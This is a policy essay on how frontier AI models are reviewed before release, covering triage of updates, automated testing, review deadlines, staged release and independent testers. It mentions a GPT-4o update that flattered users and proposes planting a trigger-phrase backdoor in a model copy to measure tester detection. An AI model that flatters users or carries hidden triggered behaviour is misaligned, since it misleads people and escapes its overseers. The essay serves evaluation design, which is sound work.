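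Governments are working on shared methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has written guidance for outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first best-practice document.

Developers may train their models on a common test if it is public. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new programme from the US standards agency NIST that tests models on hidden data. Hiding the data makes it harder for a model to have learned the answers in advance, but someone still has to replace the test when it becomes too easy for the models.

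### Reviewing only what changed

When a developer updates a model it has already reviewed, it can save time by examining only the changes. Environmental agencies do something similar when they base a project's review on an earlier one. For the Macondo oil well, this practice carried an unrealistic oil-spill estimate from the earlier reviews into the later decision.

The method is riskier for AI, because developers can't clearly separate what has changed from what hasn't. Further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new model may score about the same as its predecessor on general tests but be better at something dangerous. A developer can safely save time by not designing new tests for every update, but it should rerun all the old ones, which takes little work if they are automated.

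It should also compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a developer orders a full review whenever a model scores more than 5% above its predecessor, and each update raises the score by 4%. After ten updates, the score will have risen by 48% without a full review.

A regular review date would also limit this kind of drift. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do.

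### Automated tests

Automation cuts much of the staff time a review needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model with earlier ones, mostly through automated tests, takes days. For models near a danger threshold, testing for specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying.

The laboratory studies of rare targets are one argument for automation. People become less alert when they almost never find anything, whereas a program applies the same rule to every model. But the person who reads the program's warnings can still get used to ignoring them.

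An automated test finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for. None of the tests on GPT-4o's update measured flattery, for example. Automating the first pass is therefore likely to be safe if it gives experts more time for unfamiliar problems, but less safe if it replaces some of those experts.

Testers also have to check the automation, particularly if one AI model grades another. A person might regrade a random sample by hand. If they find no grading mistakes in 60 answers, the true error rate is probably below 5%. This sample would not reveal failures that occur only on the rare dangerous answers, so testers should check some of those separately.

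### Short reviews for low-risk releases

Triage can reduce the number of missed flaws without adding review time. Suppose a team has 200 review days a year for 2 novel models and 18 updates. Each novel model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and each update has a 2% chance. The chance of finding a flaw within t days is 1 − exp(−0.1t), a slower rate than in the first section's example.

If every release gets 10 days, the team misses 37% of the flaws. The expected number of flaws a year is 2 × 0.30 + 18 × 0.02 = 0.96, so the team misses about 0.35 of them. The table compares this with two kinds of triage. The last column assumes that the team mistakes one novel model for an update and doesn't use the days it would have spent on that model.

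| Division of the 200 days | Days per novel model | Days per update | Missed flaws a year | Missed flaws with one model misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 10 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Steep triage | 55 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Milder triage | 34 | 7⅓ | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Steep triage cuts missed flaws by more than a third when every model is filed correctly, but if one is misfiled, it misses more flaws than giving every release equal time. The misfiled model gets 5 days of review, and the other 50 days it should have had are wasted. If the team spread those 50 days over all 19 releases on the short route, it would miss 0.31 flaws, still fewer than with equal time.

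The milder version is better in both columns. By the 34th day, the team has found nearly all the flaws it can find in a novel model, so it would achieve more by spending another 21 days on updates. The best way to divide the time depends on the invented numbers, and a flaw in a novel model may well do more damage than one in an update. Still, a team that is unsure whether it has sorted models correctly has good reason not to make the short route very short.

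Developers already sort models in this way. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that let a model skip detailed assessment if its training used less than a set amount of computing power. These companies make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Some developers also watch test scores during training for signs that a model needs a longer review.

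The findings on environmental exclusions apply fairly well to AI review, because AI developers also gain from using the shorter route. A developer could describe a large change as an update, much as some oil companies left pipelines out of their applications. Random checks would rarely catch this. If the team fully reviewed 2 of its 19 short-route releases each year, it would have about a one in ten chance of picking a misfiled model. Automatically requiring a full review after an unexpected jump in test scores would probably work better.

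The safety of triage also depends on who sorts the models. Under Executive Order 14409, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the US government asks to examine. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article argues that nobody outside this arrangement can catch mistakes, and proposes giving the assessment to research centres that work for the government and take no money from developers. It accepts that this would take longer. The extra time may be worthwhile, since one misclassified model can cancel a year's benefit from triage.

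### What should happen when time runs out?

The finding that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems may apply to AI even without a legal deadline, because a launch date can put similar pressure on testers who want to keep their access.

If an unfinished review counts as approval, the developer benefits from answering questions slowly. If it counts as refusal, a reviewer who is short of staff or in no hurry may hold up harmless models. Letting reviewers extend the deadline if they publish a reason reduces both problems. But if they lose money or future access by extending it, they will face the same pressure to finish on time.

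If time runs out before a review is finished, the next step could also depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A small update to a model on the company's own servers might go ahead under close monitoring, while a model that anyone can download should wait. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can't block a release, so the developer can go ahead in either case.

#### Pausing the clock

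The review clock should run only while testers have the right version of the model, a working connection and the documents they need. If testers spend six days of a 20-day review waiting for documents, their chance of finding a flaw in the triage example falls from 86% to 75%. If the clock were paused during the wait, the developer's delay would postpone the release instead of reducing the time for testing.

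Reviewers could abuse pauses by asking for documents they don't need, so each pause should be recorded with the reason for it and who was responsible. Consistent records, which US environmental agencies lack, would also let researchers subtract the pauses from review times.

A big change to the model should also restart part of the review period. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one released.

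#### A minimum testing time

A minimum review time, such as the EU code's 20 business days, guards against shallow reviews. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The researchers found no developer that had given outside testers more than 20 business days, so in practice the minimum may already be the maximum. In the triage example, reviewers would find 86% of flaws in 20 days and 39% in five.

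But a minimum for every release would conflict with triage. The team in the example has 200 days, but spending 20 on each of its 20 releases would take 400. Charnock and colleagues keep the 20-day minimum even for the lightest level of access, which they consider suitable for minor updates. That level limits how deeply testers can examine the model but does not reduce the number of days. Applying the minimum only to novel models would save more time, if the sorting is reliable.

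The review period should also end early enough for the developer to fix what testers find and for the testers to check the fixes. OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Testers could reasonably ask developers to allow time for fixes before release.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group first and continue testing while that group uses it. Most people still wait, but some get the benefits sooner. The Frontier Model Forum describes early access for trusted partners and limits on how much each person can use a model. The preview of GPT-5.6 worked similarly. Drug companies also continue some safety studies after approval.

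Early use can reveal problems that formal tests miss, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. But a small group is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a preview with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of producing at least one case. With 30,000 users the chance is 95%, but the model would harm three of them on average.

Trusted partners are also unlikely to try to build a weapon or rob a bank, so a preview without incidents provides little evidence about misuse. Testers have to examine misuse by attacking the safeguards.

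The Frontier Model Forum adds that the ability to change a release quickly helps mainly with harms that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe ones. Staged release is likely to be safe for problems such as flattery if the developer monitors early use, keeps the old version ready and has already decided who can withdraw the new one. It is a poor substitute for testing if the model could help someone cause a disaster within hours.

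### Where the comparisons fail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall downloaded copies. People can also retrain those copies and may remove the safeguards. By contrast, a regulator can take a drug off the market, and a court can cancel a dam's approval before anyone builds it. Evidence about the value of monitoring drugs or hosted models after release therefore applies poorly to published weights, and testers should try retraining the model before release.

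AI systems also change faster than most things that need approval. A drug keeps the same molecule, but a developer may retrain a model or connect it to new tools every few weeks, so an old approval may no longer apply to the version people are using. Expiry dates would help, but a large change should prompt a new review even if the old approval hasn't expired.

The hardest difference to fix between AI testing and other kinds of review is that AI testers depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may also face legal threats. A rule that works for ethics boards, such as letting reviewers extend a deadline, may therefore achieve little in AI if testers are afraid to use it.

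Draft EU rules and a law in Illinois could make testers less dependent on developers. The EU rules would give evaluators access to model weights, hosting systems and every level of access that a developer's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is different from testing each model before release.

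Voluntary access has also improved, though by less than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad the programme existed at all, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge.

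### How a review could measure itself

With a few changes, developers and testers could find out how many flaws they miss and whether a faster review makes them miss more.

The first step could be a test with a planted flaw, like the GAO's fake surgical gel. A developer could train a copy of a model to misbehave in a harmless but detectable way, for example by revealing an invented password whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers would receive that copy and a normal one without knowing which was which. Without the normal copy, a team that reported a flaw in every model would get a perfect score.

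If testers found 14 of 20 planted flaws, their estimated detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. A developer could plant several flaws in one copy to avoid paying for 20 separate reviews. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the result would be more useful for comparing one-week and four-week reviews than for estimating how many real flaws testers miss.

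Two teams could also review the same model without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 8 flaws, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if the teams work independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 12:

total flaws ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12.

Together the teams found 10 problems, which leaves about 2 that neither noticed. If both teams tend to miss the same kinds of problem, the real number missed is higher. The method is expensive, so a developer might use it on one release in ten, chosen at random.

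Few developers appear to have promised anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's safety framework for lacking an explicit commitment to have outsiders repeat any of its evaluations. Rivals could act as the second team, since they have the skills and a reason to look hard. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed testing each other's models, according to a September report by 杨.

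Recording queue time and examination time separately would take much less work. The developer's servers can log when and how much testers use a model. Testers would only have to add the hours they spend designing tests and reading results, and the dates when they were waiting. Anyone who later claimed to have sped up reviews could then show which part had become shorter.

Developers should also keep a log of harms and serious flaws discovered after release. For each one, they would record whether it was present at review, whether a test could have found it, and how long reviewers had examined the model. They also need to log releases with no known problems, because they can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

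The incident reports that California's SB 53 requires could supply part of such a log. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and asks how officials should sort the reports. Serious incidents will hopefully be too rare to use for comparing review methods, so developers could also count smaller failures, such as the general ways around a model's safeguards that people find in its first 90 days.

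A count of problems found after release can fall simply because people look for them less. Every release would therefore need the same amount of testing afterwards, preferably by people who don't know whether its review was long or short.
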